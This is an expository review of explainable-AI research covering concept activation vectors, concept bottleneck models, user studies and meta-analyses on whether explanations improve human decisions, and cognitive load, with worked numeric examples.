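A heat map shows a location and a prototype shows a resemblance, but the reader still has to guess which pattern the model found. A concept-based explanation puts the pattern into words, such as "this bird is a Savannah sparrow because its chest is striped." Birdwatchers and doctors already reason with features like these, so they might find these explanations easier to check. Researchers can look for traces of a concept in a trained model, or build a model that must base its decision on named concepts.

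### Finding a concept inside a trained model

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras. The analyst collects photographs of striped things and some random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations, the numbers one layer produces for each image. A simple program then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

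The analyst then measures how the zebra score changes in this direction. If a stands for an image's activations and h for the zebra score, the sensitivity is

S = ∇h(a) · v

The formula multiplies the score's gradient for each activation by the matching number in v and adds the products. Suppose a layer has only two activations, v is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient for one zebra photograph is (2, −0.5). Then S is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, so a step of 0.1 towards "striped" raises the zebra score by about 0.08.

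If S is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the class gets a score of 0.9 for stripes. Only the sign of S counts, so a concept that barely matters can score as high as an important one. Even a random set of images yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the calculation, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ consistently from 0.5.

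"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution: Quantitative Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV)" describes a method that scores how strongly a human concept influences a model's predictions. The method was tried on a model that grades diabetic eye disease, which often mistook mild disease for moderate. The scores suggested a possible reason: when predicting the mild grade, the model responded to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The doctor consulted for the study wanted to tell the model to give this sign less weight. This feedback was more specific than a heat map would allow, but it came from only one doctor, and the study did not test whether such scores improve diagnoses. Its experiment with 50 people covered only heat maps, and participants did little better than chance at using them to judge whether a network relied on a picture or its caption.

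The vector also depends on the example images. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, computed vectors for 32 concepts in one model, once with each of two image collections. The vectors generally recognised their concepts well, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. They also tested a simpler method that fits a weighted list of concepts to a model's predictions. For the same model's "hockey arena" output, the method listed grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one collection, and plaything and road with the other. Someone who saw only one of these lists could not tell how much it depended on the choice of images.

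According to *Explaining Explainability* (2024), a concept's vectors can also be inconsistent between layers, mixed up with other concepts, or dependent on where in the image the concept appears.

### Building concepts into the model

A concept bottleneck model first converts the input into values for a list of named concepts, then makes its decision from those values alone. A user who disagrees with one of the values can therefore change it and see the resulting decision.

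Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, used a concept bottleneck model to distinguish Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. Each of its six concepts has a value between −1 (absent) and +1 (present). The model multiplies each value by a fixed weight and adds the results, and a positive total means Savannah. The example below uses the same calculation with invented numbers.

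| Concept | Weight | Model's value | Contribution | Contribution after overwrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | −0.8 | −0.5 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Warm-coloured chest | −1.2 | +0.2 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Plain sides | −0.9 | +0.3 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Crested head | +0.7 | −0.4 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| White throat | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.54 | +0.54 |
| Striped chest | +1.5 | −0.6 | −0.90 | +1.50 |
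| **Total** | | | **−0.75** | **+1.65** |

A total of −0.75 corresponds to a 32 per cent probability of Savannah, so the model's answer is Le Conte's. The user can see dark streaks on the bird's chest and clicks the grey "striped chest" box. The box turns blue and its value becomes +1. The total rises to 1.65, the probability rises to 84 per cent, and the answer changes to Savannah. This shows the user that the model answered Le Conte's because it had not detected the stripes.

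Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that replacing a model's predicted concepts with their true values usually made its final predictions more accurate. But the true values came from the dataset, so the result does not show that people would make the right corrections. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, also object that users can inspect how the model gets from concepts to a prediction, but not how it gets from the input to the concepts. A user can see that the model found no stripes, for example, but not why.

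### An experiment with emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues tested whether people decide better with such a model in two studies of 705 British adults without special expertise. In one, 363 participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 identified sparrows. The researchers expected participants to be familiar with emails, though the concepts were open to interpretation. They expected the birds to be unfamiliar, but with concepts that were easy to see.

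In each study, participants had either no support, the model's label alone, the label with its six concepts, or the label with concepts they could edit. Everyone judged ten items without feedback. The model was right on eight of them, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 80 per cent.

| Support | Emails: correct | Birds: correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
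| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than alone, with no detectable difference between the three. The concepts made a difference mainly when the model was wrong. On those emails, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the label. People with no support did about as well as those who saw fixed concepts, so the concepts may have protected people from a misleading label without otherwise helping much. The difference between fixed concepts and the label alone only just reached statistical significance, and each person saw two wrong predictions, drawn from a pool of six emails. Editable concepts showed no clear advantage over the label alone when the model was wrong.

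For birds, both groups with concepts clearly outperformed the unaided group, by nine or ten points. The label-only group did not clearly outperform it, but its six-point lead was still most of the improvement seen with concepts. The direct comparison between concepts and label alone was inconclusive, so these results don't establish that concepts helped more than the label did.

The researchers also excluded 209 of the bird study's 551 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and 130 of those who failed were in the unaided group. If the exclusions left an unusually attentive unaided group, the study may understate the benefit of support. The researchers assigned the last 151 participants to conditions that needed more people rather than at random, but the results held when they analysed only the first 400.

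### Who edits the concepts

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did so (31 of 87 for emails and 30 of 86 for birds). The others mostly used the feature as intended. Including those who made no edits, participants who could edit changed 33 per cent of the wrongly detected bird concepts and 5 per cent of the correct ones. For emails, the figures were 22 and 9 per cent.

Editing concepts was associated with better decisions only for birds. Participants identified 88 per cent of birds correctly when they had edited a concept and 79 per cent when they had not, while for emails the figures were 82 and 83 per cent. Excluding people who never edited raises accuracy on birds to 86 per cent, which is higher than the label-only group's 79 per cent by a margin that is just statistically significant.

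This comparison is no longer random, because people chose whether to edit, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues reply that self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since leaving out non-editors did not produce a comparable improvement for emails. Their supplementary figures weaken that reply, because they show an improvement for emails too, though a smaller one than for birds. When non-editors were left out, the odds of a correct judgement, relative to no support, rose from 1.65 to 2.04 times for emails and from 1.98 to 2.69 times for birds.

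For emails, confidence did not differ between the four groups. For birds, people with editable concepts were more confident than unaided people (a median of 4 against 3 on a scale from 0 to 6), but not detectably more confident than people who saw only the label.

Overall trust in the model did not differ between the kinds of support either. Among those who edited, ratings were lower than with the label alone on one of eight questions, about whether the system could outperform a novice. The median rating out of 7 was 3.5 rather than 4 for emails, and 4 rather than 5 for birds. Seeing the model's mistakes may have lowered their opinion of it, or people with a low opinion may have been more inclined to edit. A lower rating is not necessarily bad, since the model was wrong in a fifth of the cases.

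Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models are most likely to help when the task is hard, the concepts are easy to identify and users interact with them. This is plausible, but their two tasks differed in difficulty, subject and how clear the concepts were, so the study cannot show which difference mattered.

### Dermatologists and card players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier pair of experiments that included specialists. Twelve dermatology doctors and trainees each classified ten skin images as either melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on seven of the ten. It used 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", which the participants could change with sliders. Half of the participants also saw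 heat maps.

Seven of the 12 doctors edited concepts. Their accuracy was 78.6 per cent, compared with 78.0 per cent for the other five. Doctors agreed with the model on 82 per cent of the images where they left the concepts alone, but with its original answer on only 66 per cent of the images where they edited something. Furby and colleagues see the lower figure as a sign of better-calibrated trust, because it is closer to the model's accuracy of 70 per cent. But the disagreement may have caused the editing, since a doctor who already disagrees with the diagnosis has more reason to start editing.

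The second experiment had 104 lay participants, mostly university staff and students, who played Blackjack with advice from either a very accurate or a less accurate model. Showing the concepts increased agreement with the model. Agreement was also higher on moves where players edited a concept (87 per cent) than on moves where they didn't (77 per cent). But the 87 per cent includes matches with any of the model's answers, before or after the edits. Agreement with the original answer was 77 per cent in both cases. Players could edit the concepts until the model recommended the move they already preferred, which would raise agreement without changing their minds.

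Editing did not significantly improve accuracy, but seeing the concepts did, compared with seeing only the recommendation. Players using the accurate model chose the best move 91 per cent of the time when they saw the concepts and 85 per cent when they did not. For the less accurate model, the figures were 81 and 78 per cent. The evidence is thin because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in only one direction, and the result (p = 0.042) would have missed the usual threshold in a two-tailed test.

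Bogani and colleagues criticise several aspects of the design. Each Blackjack condition had only 13 people, and the game is not typical of the tasks these models are built for. The sliders offered intermediate values for concepts that are either true or false, such as whether the dealer's card counts as ten, and players may not have known what a half-true value meant. No group played without AI. The dermatology experiment was more realistic, but every doctor had the prediction, the concepts and the sliders, so it cannot separate their effects. With 12 participants, it also could have detected only a very large benefit.

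### When the concepts themselves are wrong

A concept can help a user only if the model detects it correctly. In the sparrow model, f classified all 59 test photographs correctly when it was given the annotated concepts, but the complete model classified only about 81 per cent correctly, so the species errors came from detecting the concepts. The model detected a striped chest in nearly every bird annotated with one, but almost half of its striped-chest detections were false according to the annotations. The email model was worse on rare concepts. It detected "attachment interaction" in only 7 per cent of the emails annotated with it, so a user could read an email asking them to open a file while a grey box below it indicated that the email contained no such request.

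Wrong concepts may lead people to reject a correct answer. Bogani and colleagues explored this in the bird study using only photographs that the model had classified correctly. As the number of wrong concepts rose, people seemed less likely to follow the model if the concepts were fixed, but not if they were editable. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but neither trend was clear alone, and no photograph had more than two wrong concepts.

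A concept's name can also mean something different to the user than it did in training. The detector behind the "crested head" box had learned from images annotated "brown crown", which describes a colour, but the instructions told participants to look for a small tuft of feathers. If the box is blue for a Savannah sparrow with a brown crown and no tuft, a participant who follows the instructions will switch it off and push the model towards the wrong species. Similarly, the detector behind the "eyebrow" box had learned from annotations of the nape, the back of the neck.

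Vague concepts are hard to use even when the name fits. When two of the researchers independently marked which concepts were present in the study's items, they agreed 90 per cent of the time for birds but only 74 per cent for emails. If even the researchers disagree about a quarter of the email concepts, a participant can hardly tell which boxes need correcting.

### Information that leaks past the concepts

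The boxes on the screen are either blue or grey, but the model uses the exact values behind them. In the invented sparrow example, raising "striped chest" from −0.6 to −0.05 leaves the box grey but lifts the total just above zero, which changes the answer to Savannah. Bogani and colleagues warned participants that the same combination of boxes could lead to different answers.

Such differences are legitimate if the value reflects only how clearly the model detects stripes. Concept leakage occurs when the values also carry information unrelated to the named concept. It can arise in joint training, when engineers train g and f together. As *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) explains, f then learns from the probabilities that g produces, not from true yes-or-no values. For example, training might lead g to give "white throat" a value of 0.7 for birds photographed in a marsh and 0.9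 for birds elsewhere, because the habitat helps to predict the species. The box would be blue in both cases, and the user would see no sign that the marsh had affected the value.

Leakage makes the explanation less faithful, because the named concepts no longer account for the decision. Overwriting a concept's value also deletes the information hidden in it, so a correct edit may produce a worse answer. Koh and colleagues found that true concept values did not improve one kind of model, which was trained on concepts and final answers jointly, with far more weight on the accuracy of the answers. Leakage would produce this result, although it may not be the only cause.

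Engineers can reduce the problem by training the two parts separately, as Bogani and colleagues did. Their f learned only from annotated yes-or-no concepts, so it could not pick up a code. The drawback is that f can then use only what the chosen concepts describe, even when six concepts are too few to decide a case.

### How many concepts people will read

Adding concepts would give the model more information, but readers soon have too many to check. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 125 online participants. Common methods at the time used between 112 and 1,197 concepts. Participants looked at a photograph, ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 listed concepts it contained, and chose which of four scenes the model had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

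| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Time per image | Model's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | not asked | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Longer lists took more time because participants had to judge every item. But they spent less time on each concept, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts compared with 2.2 seconds with eight, and missed more of them. The extra concepts did not help them predict the model, and even the shortest list was barely better than example images that took a third less time. The concept lists also look slightly better in the last column than they should, because the researchers calculated those groups' predictions from the ticked concepts.

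When participants chose among lists of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, knowing that longer lists explained more of the model's predictions correctly, 82 per cent chose 8, 16 or 32 and only 6 per cent chose 64. The study's recommended maximum of 32 is based on these preferences, although recognition was already declining with far fewer concepts. Bogani and colleagues used six concepts to limit cognitive load, while Furby and colleagues put their 22 in a scrolling list.

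### Heat maps of concepts

A list of concepts does not show where in an image the model found them. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) combines concepts with heat maps. Its program gets candidate concepts for each class from a language model, finds and outlines them in images, and builds a concept activation vector from each set of outlined regions. For a new image, it draws a separate heat map for each concept, such as "yellow beak", and estimates how much that concept contributed to the prediction. In principle, a user could then see that the model had mistaken a shadow for a stripe.

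In the ConEx user study, 58 people saw an image with one concept highlighted and matched it to one of five candidate explanations, each made up of typical examples. They were right 72 per cent of the time with ConEx, compared with 58 and 34 per cent for two earlier methods and 20 per cent for guessing. People could therefore recognise what the highlighted regions had in common. This is more basic than predicting the model's output, spotting a mistake or making a decision, which the study did not test.

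Parchami-Araghi and colleagues question whether a model's concepts should have to match human ones. Their model learns its own concepts during training, and some of these, such as the pale stripe on a dog's face, do not match any part that human annotators had marked. The concepts are part of the model's calculation, so their contributions add up exactly to its score. The reader has to work out what each concept means from example images. In a study with 38 volunteers, adding heat maps to these images raised the concepts' interpretability ratings, by about half a point out of five for simple patterns such as curves. The volunteers rated the concepts one at a time and did not use them to judge a decision.

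## Do explanations improve decisions beyond the prediction alone?

In most of the experiments on heat maps and named concepts, the AI's prediction clearly helped, and the explanation added a smaller, uncertain benefit. A small benefit is easy to miss in an experiment with ten clinicians, or even a few hundred volunteers, so some researchers have pooled the results of many experiments. Others have tried to work out when an explanation could help at all.

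### Choosing the baseline

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked 102 people online whether the fat content of 24 plates of food exceeded a given percentage. People without any support were right 46 per cent of the time, those who saw only an AI's recommendations 68 per cent, and those who also saw explanations 74 per cent. The recommendations therefore account for 22 percentage points of the 28-point gain over no support, and the explanations for six.

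Even those six points are uncertain, because only 19 people saw the recommendations alone and the statistical test treated about 2,000 decisions by 84 people as independent. But a near-identical repeat gave the same main results. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time, so people with explanations did no better than if they had copied every recommendation.

Some experiments don't test how people decide when they see a model's prediction without an explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a study in which five anaesthetists used records of past operations to judge which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. The anaesthetists did better with a model and its SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge, but they were never tested with the prediction alone.

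### Pooled results

Meta-analyses express results from different tasks on a common scale. The standardised mean difference (SMD) is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. Suppose people who see only the AI's prediction make 70 per cent of their decisions correctly, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If adding explanations improved accuracy by an SMD of 0.5, the average would rise to 75 per cent. With an SMD of 0.1, it would rise to 71 per cent.

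In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles to compare AI support that included explanations with no support (4,589 participants) and with AI support without explanations (7,706 participants). Every study scored decisions as right or wrong, showed explanations during the task, and assigned different people to each condition. Haag left out forward simulation and experiments in which the same people worked with and without explanations, as the neurosurgeons and ophthalmologists did.

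| Explanations compared with | SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI-only support, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| AI-only support, low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| AI-only support, some concerns about bias | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| AI-only support, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| AI-only support, feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
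| AI-only support, examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| AI-only support, counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

On a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, AI predictions with explanations improve decisions by about five points compared with no AI support, but by less than one point compared with predictions alone. The first two rows draw on different sets of studies, so the difference between them is only a rough estimate of what the prediction contributes.

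The gain over AI-only support was smaller in studies with a lower risk of bias. Haag graded each study with a checklist designed for randomised trials. Common faults were unclear methods of assigning people to groups and the exclusion of participants after assignment. Seventeen studies had a low risk of bias, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07, and its interval (−0.01 to 0.15) includes zero. The low-risk studies are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.4, again assuming a standard deviation of 10, so a large average benefit is unlikely but a small one is still possible.

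A direct test found no significant difference between the types of explanation (p = 0.49). Feature attribution is the only type with an interval entirely above zero, but the intervals overlap widely, so this does not show that it works better than the others. Haag suggests that the type matters less than how well the explanation suits the task, so the same chart may help with one decision and hinder another.

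Results also varied between studies. The I² statistic measures the share of this variation that sampling error does not explain. It was 86 per cent for the comparison with no support and 50 per cent for the comparison with AI-only support. Removing five unusual estimates from the AI-only comparison reduced its I² to 15 per cent and left the average almost unchanged, at 0.10. Most of the remaining results are therefore consistent with a small effect, although discarding extreme results makes the rest look more alike. Haag could not establish why those five differed from the rest.

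With this much heterogeneity, the average of 0.09 does not predict what explanations will do at a particular hospital or fraud desk, or show that explanations never help much. In an earlier meta-analysis of nine articles, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found an SMD of 0.59 against no assistance and 0.07 against AI-only support, with an interval for the latter of −0.15 to 0.30. For the comparison with AI-only support, they estimated that the true effect in a new study would probably lie between −0.59 and 0.74, or between a loss of six points and a gain of seven on the scale used above. This range is so wide partly because the comparison had only 999 observations.

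### The most an explanation could add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a way to estimate how much an explanation could improve decisions before testing it. They start with an ideal decision-maker who knows how often payments with each combination of facts are fraudulent and always chooses the best action. An attribution chart would not improve this person's decisions, because a program calculated it from the payment data and the model's score, and they have already used all the useful information in both. The score would not help them either if they had all the data the model uses. Explanations can therefore help only because real people miss some of the information in front of them.

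The value of the case data is

V = E[ maxₐ E(u(a, s) | x) ] − maxₐ E(u(a, s))

where x is the data for one case, s is the truth about it, and u(a, s) is the payoff from taking action a. The first term is the average payoff from choosing the best action for each case. The second is the payoff from the best single action for all cases, chosen without looking at any of them.

Suppose that 15 of every 100 payments are fraudulent and that each correct decision counts equally. Approving everything gets 85 right. If perfect use of the data would get 95 right, the data can add ten correct decisions. Analysts who see the AI's prediction without an explanation already capture some of that value. To find out how much, Guo and colleagues calculate how many payments an ideal decision-maker could get right by seeing only these analysts' decisions. If the answer is 91, an explanation can add at most four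 more correct decisions. An experiment then measures how many of those four the analysts gain. People who start out doing worse than approving everything can gain more than the limit, but Guo and colleagues consider this a sign of a badly designed task, since telling people how rare fraud is would also help them.

They applied this method to two published experiments. In the first, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the value available in the text. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the second experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The explanations contained almost no useful information that people were not already using. Across four kinds of explanation and two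 sets of reviews, the effects ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of one.

The method accounts for the difference between the tasks, but it is less informative about the explanations. Highlighting random words in the hotel reviews raised accuracy by 7 points, and the interval (3 to 10) overlaps the one for the real highlights (7 to 13). Much of the gain may have come from people reading more closely. Guo and colleagues already knew the results of both experiments, so the reanalysis does not test whether the method can predict them. The method's practical advice is still sensible, which is to test people without explanations first, find out what they miss, and choose an explanation that supplies it.

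### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) propose in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Their standard is complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. This is a higher standard than beating AI-only support.

In their clearest example, an AI answers "yes" when asked whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit, and highlights the path. Solving the maze could take the user minutes, but checking whether the highlighted path crosses a wall takes seconds. The user accepts the paths that work and solves the other mazes without help. Checking can confirm a "yes" but can't refute it, because a faulty path does not prove that no path exists.

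Even an inaccurate AI can be useful if its answers are easy to check. Suppose an AI names the right object in 10 per cent of photographs and a person does so in 80 per cent. If the person can always tell from the explanation whether the AI is right, they accept its correct answers and get 80 per cent of the remaining photographs right, which gives 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 82 per cent overall.

A prediction that a defendant will reoffend is at the other extreme. A chart can show that age and previous arrests raised the score, but nothing available to the judge can settle whether the prediction is right, because the outcome lies in the future and depends partly on chance. Similar explanations can differ in how much they let people check. If an AI answers "Ulm" when asked where Einstein was born and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can confirm the answer. But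 if it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader has to read the rest of the review to find out that the reviewer hated the film and the AI was wrong.

Fok and Weld classified 29 published results. All five with explanations that let people check the AI's answer achieved complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 did not, and in the remaining three, people also achieved it with only predictions and confidence scores. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were public, which makes it easy to fit the categories to the outcomes.

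On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision, since a path through the maze is just as easy to check if the AI didn't find it the way its explanation describes. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn an AI's strengths over time, and that an explanation can expose a gross error, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. They expect such cases to be rare. An AI can have plausible reasons for a wrong answer, and a user who spots a bad reason may reject an answer that is correct.

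Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation can help even if people cannot use it to check whether a particular answer is right. It can draw their attention to information they have overlooked or help them see that the model is unreliable. The hotel reviews are a possible example, since highlighted words cannot verify that a review is fake, but random highlights also helped, which weakens the example.

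People may also learn over many cases what they cannot check in a single case. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies, comparing people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. When people saw explanations but never learned the correct answers, the combination did worse (standardised mean difference −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they saw explanations and learned the correct answer after each case, the estimate was 0.30 (interval −0.18 to 0.48). Only 24 results came from studies with both explanations and feedback, and no study assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. Prompt feedback is also hard to provide in many real jobs. For example, an analyst who blocks a payment may never find out whether it was legitimate.

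*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest gains from an explanation. Eighty students, in four groups of 20, answered ten questions from the US law school admission test with advice from ChatGPT-5. Students who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5 per cent right, while those who also saw its written reasoning got 72.5 per cent, well above the AI's own 60 per cent. Those who saw the reasoning accepted more of the AI's correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. On visual puzzles, written explanations from an older model brought no gain over the prediction alone.

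This contrast could arise because some explanations are easier to check than others. Readers can compare a written argument with a written question, but they have to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. Yet explanations written by experts, which readers could also compare with the question, raised accuracy only to 55.5 per cent. The two tasks also used different models, and the explanations differed in quality, so Cohen and colleagues do not attribute the result to any single cause.

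### What a study needs to show a gain

Besides AI-only support, a study needs enough cases in which the AI is wrong. Otherwise, as with the ultrasound images, explanations may raise accuracy just by persuading people to follow a model that is more accurate than they are. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations led people to accept correct advice more often (up from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent), but people overrode wrong advice about as often as before (40.0 per cent without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them). The gain is therefore no evidence that they had become better at telling good advice from bad. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, with no meaningful gain in accuracy.

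Studies should test explanations on the decision itself, because results from a substitute task may not carry over. Buçinca and colleagues asked one group to judge the fat content of plates of food and another group, of 183 people, to predict the AI's answer. Both groups saw two kinds of explanation, one showing four similar plates and the other listing ingredients the AI had recognised. People predicting the AI's answer did equally well with both (64 per cent) and mostly preferred the similar plates. People judging the food mostly preferred the ingredient lists, but when the AI was wrong, they were right only 48 per cent of the time with the lists, compared with 63 per cent with the similar plates. A designer who relied on the prediction task, known as forward simulation, would have seen no difference in performance between the explanations, and one who relied on the decision-makers' preference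 would have chosen the explanation that led to more errors when the AI was wrong.

Details of the task can matter as much as its type. In the earlier fraud experiment, Jesus and colleagues found that analysts were less accurate with the model's score than without it, and that adding explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy. But half of the payments in that experiment were fraudulent, far more than analysts see at work. In the later experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues used the true fraud rate of 15 per cent, counted the money lost through wrong decisions, and added two kinds of sham explanation. One listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. In the table, the average time includes a ten-minute penalty for each payment passed to a senior colleague.

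| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

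The score saved the analysts time. Real explanations took up some of the time saved and did not detectably reduce losses, and sham explanations did about as well. SHAP may look slower than it is because the analysts saw it first and may have learned to ignore later explanations. The second experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change removed the earlier benefit.

Explanations also failed to improve decisions in two other real tasks. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a field experiment with people screening entries to a social-impact competition. Recommendations alone improved their decisions, while adding written explanations made them more likely to follow the recommendations without improving outcomes. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) includes data from expert dermatologists, who did no better with explanations than with AI advice alone.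 Combining independent judgements from the doctors and the AI raised accuracy by three percentage points. Explanations may therefore need to be compared with other ways of using the same prediction, as well as with the prediction alone.

Finally, a study needs to measure objective outcomes. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students answered visual puzzles on their own, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent with the AI's answer and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Confidence did not rise with the AI's answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of five after the explanation. A questionnaire at the end would have shown a benefit from the explanation that was absent from the students' accuracy.

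Even objective outcomes can be misleading when chance affects them. Fok and Weld imagine an AI giving the same advice on two identical loan applications. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so the usual measure counts following the AI as correct in one case and as over-reliance in the other, although the loan officer could not have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld recommend judging whether people defer to the AI when it is more likely to be right than they are. Researchers can estimate this only by comparing people's accuracy with the AI's over many similar cases.

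## Why can a more complete explanation take more mental effort?

People have to read an explanation even when it doesn't change their decision. For the fraud analysts, SHAP charts took up more than half of the time the risk score had saved. A fuller chart would give them more to read, but explanations can also be hard work for reasons other than length.

### Working memory and the match between display and task

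Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s from research on learning, explains mental effort by the limits of working memory. Working memory holds what a person is currently thinking about, and common estimates put its capacity at only about four to seven unrelated items.

Cognitive load theory separates mental effort by its source. Intrinsic load comes from the task itself, such as weighing a new address, an unusual hour and a high price against one another. Extraneous load comes from the presentation, such as when an analyst has to look up the code "addr_3" in a legend at the bottom of the screen. Germane load is the effort of learning something lasting, such as that a new address raises the score much less for long-standing customers.

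Experience lowers intrinsic load. An analyst who has seen many stolen cards may recognise the address, the hour and the price as one familiar pattern, which takes up a single place in working memory. Designers can change how the information is presented. *Restructure This* (2026) applies cognitive load theory to onboarding documents by dividing them into task-based sections and introducing key terms beforehand.

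Cognitive fit theory, which Iris Vessey proposed in 1991 when comparing graphs with tables, concerns the match between a display and a task. A graph suits someone who wants to see which of two quantities is growing faster, while a table suits someone who needs an exact figure. As Haag explains, people form a mental picture of a problem from both the task and the display. If the two do not match, people have to convert the information before they can use it, which takes effort and can lead to worse decisions. This may be one reason marking a location seemed to help ophthalmologists more than neurosurgeons.

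### A list of ten contributions

Suppose a fraud model scores payments from 0 to 100, the average payment scores 36, and the shop reviews every payment that scores above 50. One payment has ten contributions: +12, +8, −6, +4, −3, +2, −2, +1, −1 and +1. They add up to 16, so the payment scores 52 and goes to an analyst. The three largest add up to 14. Ignoring the signs, they account for 26 of 40 points, or 65 per cent.

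| What the reader wants to know | Three largest | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest reasons for suspicion | +12 and +8 | +12 and +8, among eight other rows |
| Total effect on the score | 14, which is 2 too low | 16 |
| Points in the customer's favour | 6 | 12 |
| Whether the postcode (+1) counted at all | Cannot tell | Yes |

An analyst who adds the three largest contributions to the average gets 50, and may wonder why the payment is on the screen. The short list also makes the customer look worse, because it shows 20 of the 28 points that raise the score but only 6 of the 12 that lower it. A fourth row reading "seven other features: +2" would correct the total but hide that these features raise the score by 8 and lower it by 6.

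The full list has none of these gaps, but its last five rows together change the score by only one point. If each row takes two seconds to read, the full list takes 14 seconds longer per payment than the short one, or 70 minutes over a day of 300 payments. People may also read a long list less carefully, as they did with the longer concept lists that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested.

Which list is best depends on what the reader needs to do. An analyst deciding what to check first needs only the top rows, someone predicting the score needs the correct total, and an auditor looking for any use of the postcode needs every row.

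### Measuring mental effort

Most studies ask people how hard they worked. The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, each rated from 0 to 100. *Processing and analysis of portable EEG data for cognitive load assessment* describes two ways to score it. The simple version averages the six ratings. In the weighted version, people choose which scale in each of the 15 pairs matters more for the task, and each scale's weight is the number of times they chose it.

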